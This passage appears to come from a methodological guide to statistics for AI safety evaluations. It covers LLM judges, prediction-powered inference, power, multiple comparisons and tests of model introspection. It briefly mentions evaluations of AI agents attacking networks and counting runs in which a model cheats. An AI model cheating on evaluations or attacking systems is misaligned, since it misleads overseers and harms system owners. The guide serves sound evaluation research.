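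Overall agreement can also mask low agreement on some criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) concerns users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of its three LLM judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

Statistical tests on a judge's raw scores can be unreliable even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated biased judges and counted how often standard tests found differences that did not exist (false positives). For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5 (*Likert data*), the false positive rate was highest at about 0.80 to 0.90 on most agreement measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. For pass-or-fail labels, higher agreement as measured by kappa did reduce the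 risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false positive rate was still about 37%.

A likely explanation is that random grading errors lower agreement but also make a small, consistent bias harder to detect. As the random errors shrink, agreement rises and the bias becomes statistically significant.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six LLM judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and he averaged the judges' scores. On 30 random essays per topic, the averaged scores had a kappa of 0.66 with the mean of two trained human raters. The LLM scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had been slightly generous to one topic and slightly harsh on another.

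### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a judge's labels for every output with human labels for a random subset. Suppose an evaluator has 550 outputs from one model and wants to know how many are harmful. The judge labels all 550, and people label a random 50 of them:

| | People: harmful | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
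| Judge: harmful | 10 | 6 |
| Judge: safe | 1 | 33 |

In this subset, the judge flags 32% of outputs and people flag 22%, so the judge overestimates the rate by an estimated 10 percentage points. The judge flags 30% of the other 500 outputs. Subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

The bias is estimated from only 50 outputs, so the interval must include the uncertainty in that estimate. A textbook 95% interval then extends 10.8 points either side of the corrected estimate, only slightly narrower than the 11.5 points from the human labels alone. An evaluator who subtracted the bias but treated all 550 labels as correct would report an interval that is far too narrow.

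A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, $\lambda$. In a form equivalent to the one in Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\bar h+\lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{rest}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where $\bar h$ is the rate according to people, and the two $\bar f$ values are the judge's rates on the remaining outputs and on the labelled ones. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. The best weight here is about 0.54. It gives an estimate of 20.9% and narrows the margin of error to 8.8 points.

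Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}.$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the total number of outputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and human labels. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.45 and the 50 human labels are equivalent to about 85. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 outputs, the method multiplied the effective number of human labels by about 1.5 when $\rho^2$ was 0.4 and by about 2.3 when it was 0.6. He considers the judge not worth using when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2.

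To compare two models, the evaluator labels a random subset of each model's outputs, so that the correction can allow for a judge that favours one model. On the essays, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random subsets, and the difference was significant in 5% of them.

For this method to work, the evaluator must choose the outputs that people label at random, because a judge's mistakes on outputs that look suspicious or are easy to grade may not resemble its mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator must also tune the judge's prompt on outputs outside this sample. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the labelled outputs than it is on the rest.

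Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels per model, and he recommends 30. Even then, a judge may agree with the human labels on every output by chance, and the method will treat it as perfect. He suggests adding two invented outputs to the labelled set, one counted as a false positive by the judge and the other as a false negative.

Eyre and Madras showed why a minimum is needed. They drew small labelled samples, each paired with 1,000 unlabelled outputs, from a dataset of more than 50,000 answers in which people had marked refusals. Across the whole dataset, PPI++ estimated the refusal rate better than human labels alone. For individual language models, it cut the error by about 30% in some cases but increased it by up to 20% in others.

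PPI++ can fail because the weight is hard to estimate. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the judge's labels and people's, divided by the variance of the judge's labels. A few labels give a poor estimate of the covariance, and dividing by a small variance magnifies the error. The variance is small when the judge gives nearly every output the same label, so the risk is greater when the behaviour is rare. Eyre and Madras reduced the problem by shrinking the weight towards zero. In the cases where PPI++ had failed, this made the final estimate's error about 10% lower than with human labels alone.

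### Changed grades behind a steady pass rate

Comparing pass rates is a poor way to check whether two graders agree. In *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint from October 2026, Epstein tested different ways of refereeing a wargame about AI agents breaking into a company's servers. Players had made 378 scripted actions over nine games. For each action, a referee set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach for it to succeed. Epstein kept the original die rolls and replaced the published rulebook with LLM judges.

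A panel of four judges changed the result of 40 actions, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The panel must therefore have changed 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.27 for that split, so even a paired test of the pass rates would not show that more than one in ten results had changed.

Some of those changes may be random. Epstein had single judges rule on the same actions a second time, and they changed 3% to 6% of their own results when they started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% when they set the number freely, as the panel's members did. He did not run the panel twice. The study also has no correct answers to check the rulings against, so it can't show whether the panel's rulings were better or worse than the rulebook's.

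The changes affected one of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work. This finding depended on 15 rulings, and it held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, held in all nine games under both. Epstein recommends reporting how many graded items each conclusion depends on, and how often a judge changes its own rulings when it grades the same items twice.

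### When people can read every output

Prediction-powered inference saves little work on a small set. If an evaluator has 60 outputs, human labels for 30 of them and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, adding the judge's labels gives an estimate about as precise as 38 human labels would give alone. Labelling the other 30 outputs by hand would give the evaluator 60 human labels.

Two people should label every output independently, in shuffled order and without knowing which model produced it. Blinding keeps their expectations about a model from influencing their labels, although a distinctive writing style can still reveal which model it is.

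Both coders need a written codebook that defines each category and gives borderline examples. They should draft it using outputs outside the evaluation set and finalise it before they start coding. A single rule can decide the result. In one test in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning left the share of ties at 0% to 2%. Adding a rule that required a tie when answers reached the same conclusion raised it to 100%.

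A codebook should also name the facts to check. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical answers and found that LLM graders using published scoring rubrics often gave the faulty answer the same score as the original. In one case the error was a hundredfold overdose. In a separate test on difficult pairs of correct and false answers, removing the criteria about specific facts raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

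Human labels need checking too. Farrow and colleagues had two clinical reviewers assess each of 117 inserted errors, and the pairs agreed 69.2% of the time on whether the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of reviews. Two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time. Agreement this close to chance means the category needs a clearer definition.

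The coders should save their original labels before discussing disagreements, and the evaluator should report the disagreements separately for each model. Suppose two models produce 30 outputs each. Both coders call 9 of the first model's outputs harmful and disagree about 3 more. For the second model, they both call 3 harmful and disagree about 2. The coders agree on 55 of the 60 outputs, but depending on how they settle the other five, the comparison could be 12 harmful outputs against 3 (Fisher's p = 0.015) or 9 against 5 (p = 0.36). The evaluator should report both extremes.

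The evaluator should decide in advance how to count outputs that a coder calls ambiguous. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, a clinician checked labels from a panel of language models. Agreement was 81.3% (kappa 0.67) when ambiguous cases counted as half agreement and 96.9% (kappa 0.97) when they counted as full agreement. Those figures imply that about 31% of the cases were ambiguous, and that agreement would have been about 66% if they had counted as disagreement. The study rejected counting them as disagreement because the clinician, in written reasons, accepted the panel's reading as defensible. The evaluator should publish the number of ambiguous cases, as with runs in which a model cheats.

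## Sample size, many comparisons and what to report

If an evaluation has too few runs to answer its question, good grading does not fix the problem. The number of runs needed can be worked out with a short calculation before the first run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. Suppose the true success rates are 30% and 60%, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With $n$ runs per model, the observed difference has a standard error of

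$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

A difference is significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that line, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.8 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,(0.21+0.24)}{0.30^2}=39.2,$$

or 40 runs per model. Fisher's exact test needs just under 50, because it is more cautious.

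The formula relies on a normal approximation, so for very small groups it is better to enumerate the possible results. With ten runs per model, there are 121 possible pairs of success counts. The table lists how many successes the new model needs for a significant result, given the older model's count, and how likely it is to reach that number.

| Older model's successes | Probability | Needed, Barnard's test | Chance | Needed, Fisher's test | Chance |
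|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 4 | 94.5% | 5 | 83.4% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 6 | 63.3% | 7 | 38.2% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 7 | 38.2% | 8 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 8 | 16.7% | 9 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 9 | 4.6% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 10 | 0.6% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 10 | 0.6% | none | 0% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% | none | 0% | none | 0% |

Multiplying each probability by the chance beside it and adding up the rows gives the power, which is 25% for Barnard's test and 12% for Fisher's. With ten attempts per checkpoint, either test would therefore usually miss an increase in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

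When the number of runs is fixed, the same calculation gives the *smallest detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the evaluation has an 80% chance of finding. If the older model succeeds 30% of the time and each model gets ten runs, the new model's true success rate must be about 89% for Barnard's test to have that chance of finding the difference, or 95% for Fisher's. By the formula, the smallest detectable rise is from 30% to 49% with 100 runs per model, and from 30% to 36% with 1,000.

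An observed difference can be significant even if it is below the smallest detectable difference. With 40 runs per model, an observed difference of about 22 points is enough to be significant. But if the true difference were 22 points, about half of such studies would not produce a significant result.

The evaluator should base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change a decision. Calculating power afterwards from the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value, since a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an apparent power of about 50%.

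These figures assume independent runs, so for repeated answers to a few prompts they apply to the effective sample size rather than the number of answers. Giving both models the same items usually reduces the number needed. For example, if 35% of items are solved only by the new model and 5% only by the older one, the formula for paired results gives about 27 shared items, compared with 40 separate runs per model. Chandrahas's software package includes a power calculator that can simulate this kind of overlap.

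### Exaggerated differences

With ten runs per model, a difference must be at least 40 points to be significant under Barnard's test. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, every significant result in favour of the new model therefore overstates its lead. The average difference among significant results is 57 points under Barnard's test and 64 under Fisher's, about twice the true difference of 30. With 40 runs per model, the average falls to about 34 points.

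Such results can also lead evaluators to plan follow-ups that are too small. When Barnard's test gives a significant result in favour of the new model, the observed rates average 17% and 74%. Putting those rates into the sample-size formula gives nine runs per model, but the true rates require 40.

When the true difference is smaller, a significant result can show the worse model ahead. At true rates of 30% and 40%, ten runs per model give a significant result only 6% of the time, and the worse model is ahead in about one in ten of those results.

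### What a non-significant result rules out

A study with 12% power will probably find no significant difference whether or not one exists. A p-value above 0.05 is therefore not evidence that two models are equal. The confidence interval for the difference shows which differences the data rule out.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. If each model answered its own set of questions, Newcombe's interval for the second model's lead runs from −6 to +14 percentage points, which rules out a lead of 20 points but not one of 10.

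To claim that two models are equivalent, the evaluator must first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits. Here, that interval runs from −4 to +12 points, so the evaluator can claim equivalence with a margin of 15 points but not with a margin of 10.

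Showing equivalence usually takes many more runs than finding a large difference. If both models have a true rate of 30%, it takes about 360 runs per model to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 10 points of each other. A developer who only wants to show that a new model's rate of harmful behaviour is less than 10 points higher needs just one of the two tests and about 260 runs per model.

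The Canadian post uses the overlap between the two models' confidence intervals to explain why scores of 83 and 87 don't show that one model is better. That conclusion is right, because even if the models answered the same 100 questions and disagreed on only four, all in the second model's favour, McNemar's exact p-value would be 0.125. But intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Scores of 78 and 90 out of 100 have overlapping Wilson intervals (69% to 85% and 83% to 94%), yet the uncorrected chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.02. Arawjo also warns that comparing error bars by eye doesn't show whether the best-scoring model is really best.

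### Many comparisons

If there are no real differences, an evaluator who runs 20 independent tests, each with a false positive rate of exactly 5%, has a chance of

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%$$

of at least one false positive. Fisher's exact test does better in tiny samples only because each test is so cautious. At its actual rate of 1.3% for ten runs per model and true rates of 50%, the chance over 20 tests is 23%.

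The chance of at least one false positive among a group of tests is the *family-wise error rate*. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. Here is the calculation for five comparisons:

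| p-value | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 4 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.020 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Two comparisons remain significant. Only the first would remain significant under Bonferroni, because it would multiply 0.011 by five as well. Without correction, four would be significant.

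Chandrahas compared nine models on the exam benchmark MMLU and applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points, but all three had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because Holm's adjusted values can't fall as the unadjusted ones rise. A normal approximation gives unadjusted p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so an analyst who tested each gap alone would have called all three significant.

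Chandrahas argues that the correction must cover every comparison performed, including those that the evaluator doesn't report. Under Holm's procedure, this wider scope didn't affect the three doubtful differences in his data. The other 33 were so clear that these three came last in the list sorted by p-value, and the procedure multiplied their p-values by 3, 2 and 1. The multipliers would have been the same if he had tested only the eight neighbouring pairs. Bonferroni would have multiplied each p-value by 36.

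Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related, but this makes the procedure too strict when they are strongly correlated. If 20 tests at the 0.05 level always gave the same result, they would together have a 5% chance of a false positive, but Holm's procedure would require a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. Tests in AI evaluations are often correlated almost this strongly because all the models answer the same items.

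The *Romano-Wolf procedure* estimates the correlation from the data. In a typical version, the software repeatedly resamples items, keeping every model's score on an item together, and shifts the results so that no model has a real advantage. It records the largest difference in each resample, measured in standard errors. The largest observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of those values. If it is, the software removes that comparison and repeats the process for the next largest.

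Arawjo found that this procedure performed well in his simulations but recommends it only for 30 items or more, because it is unstable with fewer. Holm's procedure is safer below that size. For comparisons between every pair of models, Arawjo's software also offers Shaffer's procedure, which improves on Holm's by taking into account which hypotheses can be true together. With three models, once A and B are known to differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can be true and their p-values don't need to be multiplied.

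Statistical correction cannot make up for using a small evaluation to answer too many questions. Arawjo gives the example of a grid of eight models and five prompts, which produces 780 pairwise comparisons. Under a Bonferroni correction and McNemar's exact test, one combination would have to beat another on at least 15 items, half of a 30-item set, and lose on none. The correction also increases the sample size needed. Detecting a difference between 30% and 60% with 80% power takes about 40 runs per model for a single comparison, but about 75 if the comparison is one of 20 under Bonferroni.

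An evaluator can mostly avoid this drawback by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory. If missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the evaluator can screen many behaviours without correction, then run new tests on the few that look worse. The new data must be analysed separately because the old data were used to select those behaviours. Another option is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep the average share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%. Under this procedure, four of the five comparisons in the table would count as significant.

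### Adding runs until the result is significant

Testing the same comparison repeatedly as data arrive is another form of multiple testing. For example, an evaluator might run each model ten times, find a p-value of 0.09, add ten more runs and test again. If the models are equal and each test has a 5% false positive rate, two tests at equally spaced points give an overall rate of about 8%. Five tests give 14% and ten give 19%. With no limit on the number of runs, the evaluator would almost always get a significant result eventually, even though the models are equal.

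An evaluator can test after every run without inflating the false positive rate by using a *sequential test*. Suppose an older model has a known success rate of 10% and a new model might succeed 30% of the time. The evaluator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 3 (0.30/0.10) after each success by the new model, and multiplies it by 7/9 (0.70/0.90) after each failure. The evaluator declares an improvement if the score ever reaches 20.

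If the new model's true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

$$0.1\times3+0.9\times\tfrac{7}{9}=1.$$

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter when or why the evaluator stops.

Three successes in the first four runs would bring the score to 21 and end the study. Three successes spread over ten runs would leave it at 4.6, and the evaluator could continue. At a true rate of 30%, reaching a score of 20 takes between 20 and 27 runs on average. A fixed design with an exact test needs 25 runs for 80% power. An evaluator who also gives up when the score falls to 0.2 will miss a true rate of 30% at most 20% of the time.

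The evaluator must set the two rates and the stopping scores before the first run. If early successes end the study, the observed success rate is likely to be too high, so the report should state the stopping rule beside the estimate.

### Official guidance

Government guidance on AI evaluation covers little of this. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for language-model benchmarks, and invited comments until 31 March. One of the draft's three parts is about analysing and reporting results.

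*Best Practice* (2026), released in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that document and still linked to the January draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance recommends power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, and tells evaluators to balance statistical power against cost when choosing the number of items and trials. But it excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are often the evaluations with the fewest events.

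NIST has since moved on to studies of how much AI helps people perform tasks. It opened a draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, for comment in November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence). Sample size matters a great deal in such studies. For example, only nine of the 153 participants in the trial with laboratory novices completed the main outcome.

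The Canadian post is the most specific about what to publish. It asks evaluators to state:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- what they measured, how they scored it and why they chose that method
- the model version, its settings and the prompts
- confidence intervals, in "almost all evaluations"
- known limitations, including how far people checked automated grades
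- any relationship with the model's developer

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives an example confidence interval of 74% to 89% for 83 correct answers out of 100, which matches the Wilson method. It explains the interval less accurately, as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. A second set of 100 questions would give a score inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, because both scores vary by chance.

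The post doesn't mention power, multiple comparisons or stopping rules. A small evaluation should therefore also report:

- the number of items and the number of runs per item
- the raw count in every outcome category
- the planned sample size and the smallest difference it could detect
- every comparison the evaluator made
- the rule for stopping

The Canadian post advises evaluators to withhold dangerous questions, methods for bypassing safeguards, and a large part of any test set that could end up in training data. They can still publish each model's result on every item, with the items identified only by code number. Readers could then run a paired test without seeing the questions.

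### Whether to publish statistics for very small sets

Arawjo's software sets a minimum of 15 items or human labels, which he says has a loose basis. In his simulations, controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at a sample size of 15. He also relied on Eyre and Madras's results for small labelled samples, and he needed a limit to keep the study manageable.

The limit makes sense for software that chooses methods automatically. Intervals for ratings or continuous scores depend on assumptions you can't check with ten results, and corrections for LLM judges are unreliable with so few labels.

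For pass-or-fail results, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true success rate at any sample size, if the runs are independent and share one success rate. For no successes in five runs, it extends from 0% to 52%. A reader who sees only "0 of 5" may conclude that the behaviour is rare, but reporting the interval as well shows that the result is also consistent with a rate of 50%.

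A small set can also give a clear answer. If one model succeeds in all ten runs and another fails in all ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00001, but a strict minimum sample size of 15 would keep that result from being reported. For pass-or-fail results, evaluators should publish the count and an exact confidence interval however few runs they have. Arawjo's limit is more useful for numeric scores and for corrections based on human labels.

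## Self-reports that can be checked against a known fact

A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own states, preferences, knowledge or behaviour. To grade one, an evaluator needs to know the right answer from another source. Researchers have planted a concept in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, and asked whether it notices anything. They have also trained a model to behave in a certain way and asked it to describe its behaviour. In other tests, they have asked a model what it would do in a situation and then compared its answer with what it did.

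### Hits and false alarms

The *hit rate* is the share of trials with a planted concept in which the model reports one. A *control trial* has no planted concept, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of control trials in which the model reports one.

A hit rate is uninformative without control trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. At most of the strengths tested, the model reported a planted concept in about 40% of the trials that had one. It also reported one in 42.3% of the control trials, which had none, so its reports did not indicate whether a concept had been planted.

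Suppose a model scores 4 hits in 20 trials and no false alarms in 20 control trials. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.11, the uncorrected chi-squared test gives 0.035 and Barnard's test gives 0.039. With the same rates in 100 trials of each type, Fisher's p-value is 0.0000007 and chi-squared gives 0.000002. Adding only control trials also lowers Fisher's p-value, to about 0.001 with 4 hits in 20 trials and no false alarms in 100 control trials.

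### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

A model can get more hits simply by saying yes more often. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this willingness from the ability to tell the two types of trial apart. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is higher by $d'$ when a concept is present. If $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false alarm rate and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

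$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

A model with 84% hits and 50% false alarms has the same $d'$, about 1, as a model with 50% hits and 16% false alarms, but it has a lower threshold for reporting a detection. Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checks its measuring procedure on a model trained to detect planted concepts. That model reaches a $d'$ of 5.15, which would correspond to about 99.5% hits and 0.5% false alarms if misses and false alarms were equally common.

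This measure matters for one of Macar and colleagues' main results. When they removed a pattern in Gemma's activations that is linked to refusing requests, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that training normally suppresses reports the model could make. The new rates give a $d'$ of 1.81. The old $d'$ has no finite estimate, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity, but if the true false alarm rate was 0.1%, it was 1.85. The change may therefore have made the model more willing to say yes without making it better at detecting whether a concept was planted. That would still fit their conclusion about training.

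Analysts often avoid infinite values of $d'$ by adding 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With this correction, 4 hits in 20 trials and no false alarms in 20 give a $d'$ of 1.2, while 20 hits in 100 and no false alarms in 100 give 1.7. The observed rates are the same, so when there are no false alarms, $d'$ depends heavily on the number of control trials.

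### How far to trust a single yes

By the rule of three, 100 control trials without a false alarm put the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 3%. That sounds low, but it can be too high if the state in question is rare. If a share $\pi$ of all occasions involve a planted concept, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a yes is correct:

$$P(\text{planted}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}.$$

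The table uses a hit rate of 20%. All three false alarm rates are compatible with none in 100.

| Share of occasions with a planted concept | False alarms 0.1% | False alarms 1% | False alarms 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 96% | 69% | 43% |
| 1% | 67% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 2% | 0.7% |

Experimenters usually plant a concept in about half the trials, and at that rate a yes from the model is good evidence that a concept was planted. Asking a model to report a rare fault in itself is closer to the cases in the bottom rows, where the same yes could be almost no evidence of a fault. Showing that it is better evidence than that would take about 3,000 control trials without a false alarm.

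### Predicted behaviour and trained dispositions

In an early test, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions with their behaviour. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. The other models serve as the control, because a correct prediction may not require self-knowledge. For example, if a model chooses the cautious option 80% of the time, anyone who always predicts caution will be right 80% of the time.

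Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that differences in two models' training data or in how they learn could explain why one predicts itself better. According to Lindsey, they found that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and that a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. This is a strong objection, and meeting it requires a second predictor as similar to the first model as possible, such as a copy from a slightly different training run.

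Lindsey describes two experiments on trained dispositions. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes, and the models could report those weights. The second experiment is the better test, because a model can't work out random weights from general knowledge about AI systems or people. In the risk experiment, the natural control is a model trained to avoid risk and asked the same question. If that model also describes itself as risk-seeking, its report is a false alarm. For a claim about models in general, each trained model counts as one observation, however many answers it gives, as in Gisler and colleagues' experiment.

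### Planting a concept in Claude

Lindsey's own experiment, which Anthropic announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), used concepts that the experimenter chose at random. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when he asked it about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations at one *layer*, a stage in its processing. He told the model that half the trials would include an injected thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

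Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, drawing from a list of 50 words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at its best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Fisher's exact test comparing 10 successes in 50 trials with none in 100 gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

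The 20% itself is less certain. Its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 33%, and Lindsey chose the layer and strength because they gave the best results. If the true rate were 12% in each of ten settings, the best of the ten would average about 19%. A variant of the prompt, which let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, gave 18% in 50 trials. This makes it less likely that selection explains most of the 20%, but testing new words at a setting fixed in advance would be a better check.

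The 50 trials are fairly independent, since each word appears about once on average. The control trials contain no concept, so they are repeated runs of one prompt, and the 3% limit applies only to that prompt's wording. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered yes in 20% of control trials and 42% of trials with a planted concept. Those rates give a $d'$ of only 0.64.

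### Noticing without naming

Lindsey's grader, another Claude model, counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before or while naming the concept. An answer that detected the injection but named the wrong concept counted as a failure, just like an answer that detected nothing. Lindsey looked at detection without identification separately by injecting random patterns with no known meaning, and the model detected something in 9 of 100 trials.

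*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats the experiment on two large open models and reports detection and naming separately.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a planted concept | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
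| 95% upper limit on false alarms | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Counting only correct names would have hidden most of the detections and how the models got the names wrong. Of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the planted concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably knowing what it is. The grading probably understates the gap between detection and correct naming, because the grader was told to be very lenient about names, accepting "food" for "hamburger", for example. The counts to publish here are denials, detections without the correct name, and detections with it.

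Some of the results are weaker because there were far fewer control trials than planted ones. At Qwen's worst layer, the detection rate was 3.6%. A model with a false alarm rate of 3.6% would have no false alarms in 30 control trials about a third of the time, so 30 control trials aren't enough to show that there was any detection at that layer. A few hundred more control trials would have strengthened the evidence more than thousands of extra planted trials.

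Lederman and Mahowald also kept only the injection strengths for Llama at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer, which favours high rates. They calculated all rates from coherent answers alone. Strong injections often produce garbled text, so at some settings the rates cover only a small and possibly unusual part of the trials.

### Trials that share a concept

Thousands of trials can come from a few hundred concepts, and some concepts are much easier to detect than others. Macar and colleagues planted 500 concepts in Gemma and divided them at a detection rate of 32%. The 242 easier concepts averaged 66.1%, and the other 258 averaged 8.8%. This split alone implies a correlation of at least 0.35 between trials with the same concept. So for a claim about concepts in general, the effective sample size can't exceed about 1,400, however many trials each concept gets.

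Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts at up to 75 combinations of layer and strength. They compared conditions with chi-squared tests, which treat trials with the same concept as independent. In one experiment, they put the planted word into the model's earlier reply as a hint. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, a difference so large that the dependence between trials hardly matters. That dependence matters more for their borderline results, such as p = 0.026 in another experiment. Comparing each concept's averages with a paired test would be safer.

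Macar and colleagues also chose the layer and strength that gave the highest success rate. Selection inflates a rate less when each setting has many trials, but the result still estimates the model's best performance rather than its performance at a typical setting.

### Does the disturbance itself produce the yes?

An injection might push a model towards answering yes to any question. Ordinary control trials can't reveal this because they contain no injection, so the experimenter must also inject concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

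*Introspection or confusion?*, a LessWrong post, describes a test that asks Mistral 22B and smaller models whether they detect an injected thought. Injection had the same effect on the control questions as on this detection question. Another post, *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes subtracting the shift towards yes on a factual question from the shift on the detection question.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) applied the same comparison to Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model appeared to detect concepts with 97.3% accuracy, after adjustment for its usual preference for "no". The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 24, but it also multiplied them by about 25 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations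 of layer and strength.

Larger models do better on this control. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias in Qwen and Llama, but Qwen gave false reports under stricter controls that kept the wording of the original experiment. They told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and then injected an unrelated concept. At one layer and strength, Qwen answered that it could feel its hands 29% of the time. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered yes 16.3% of the time.

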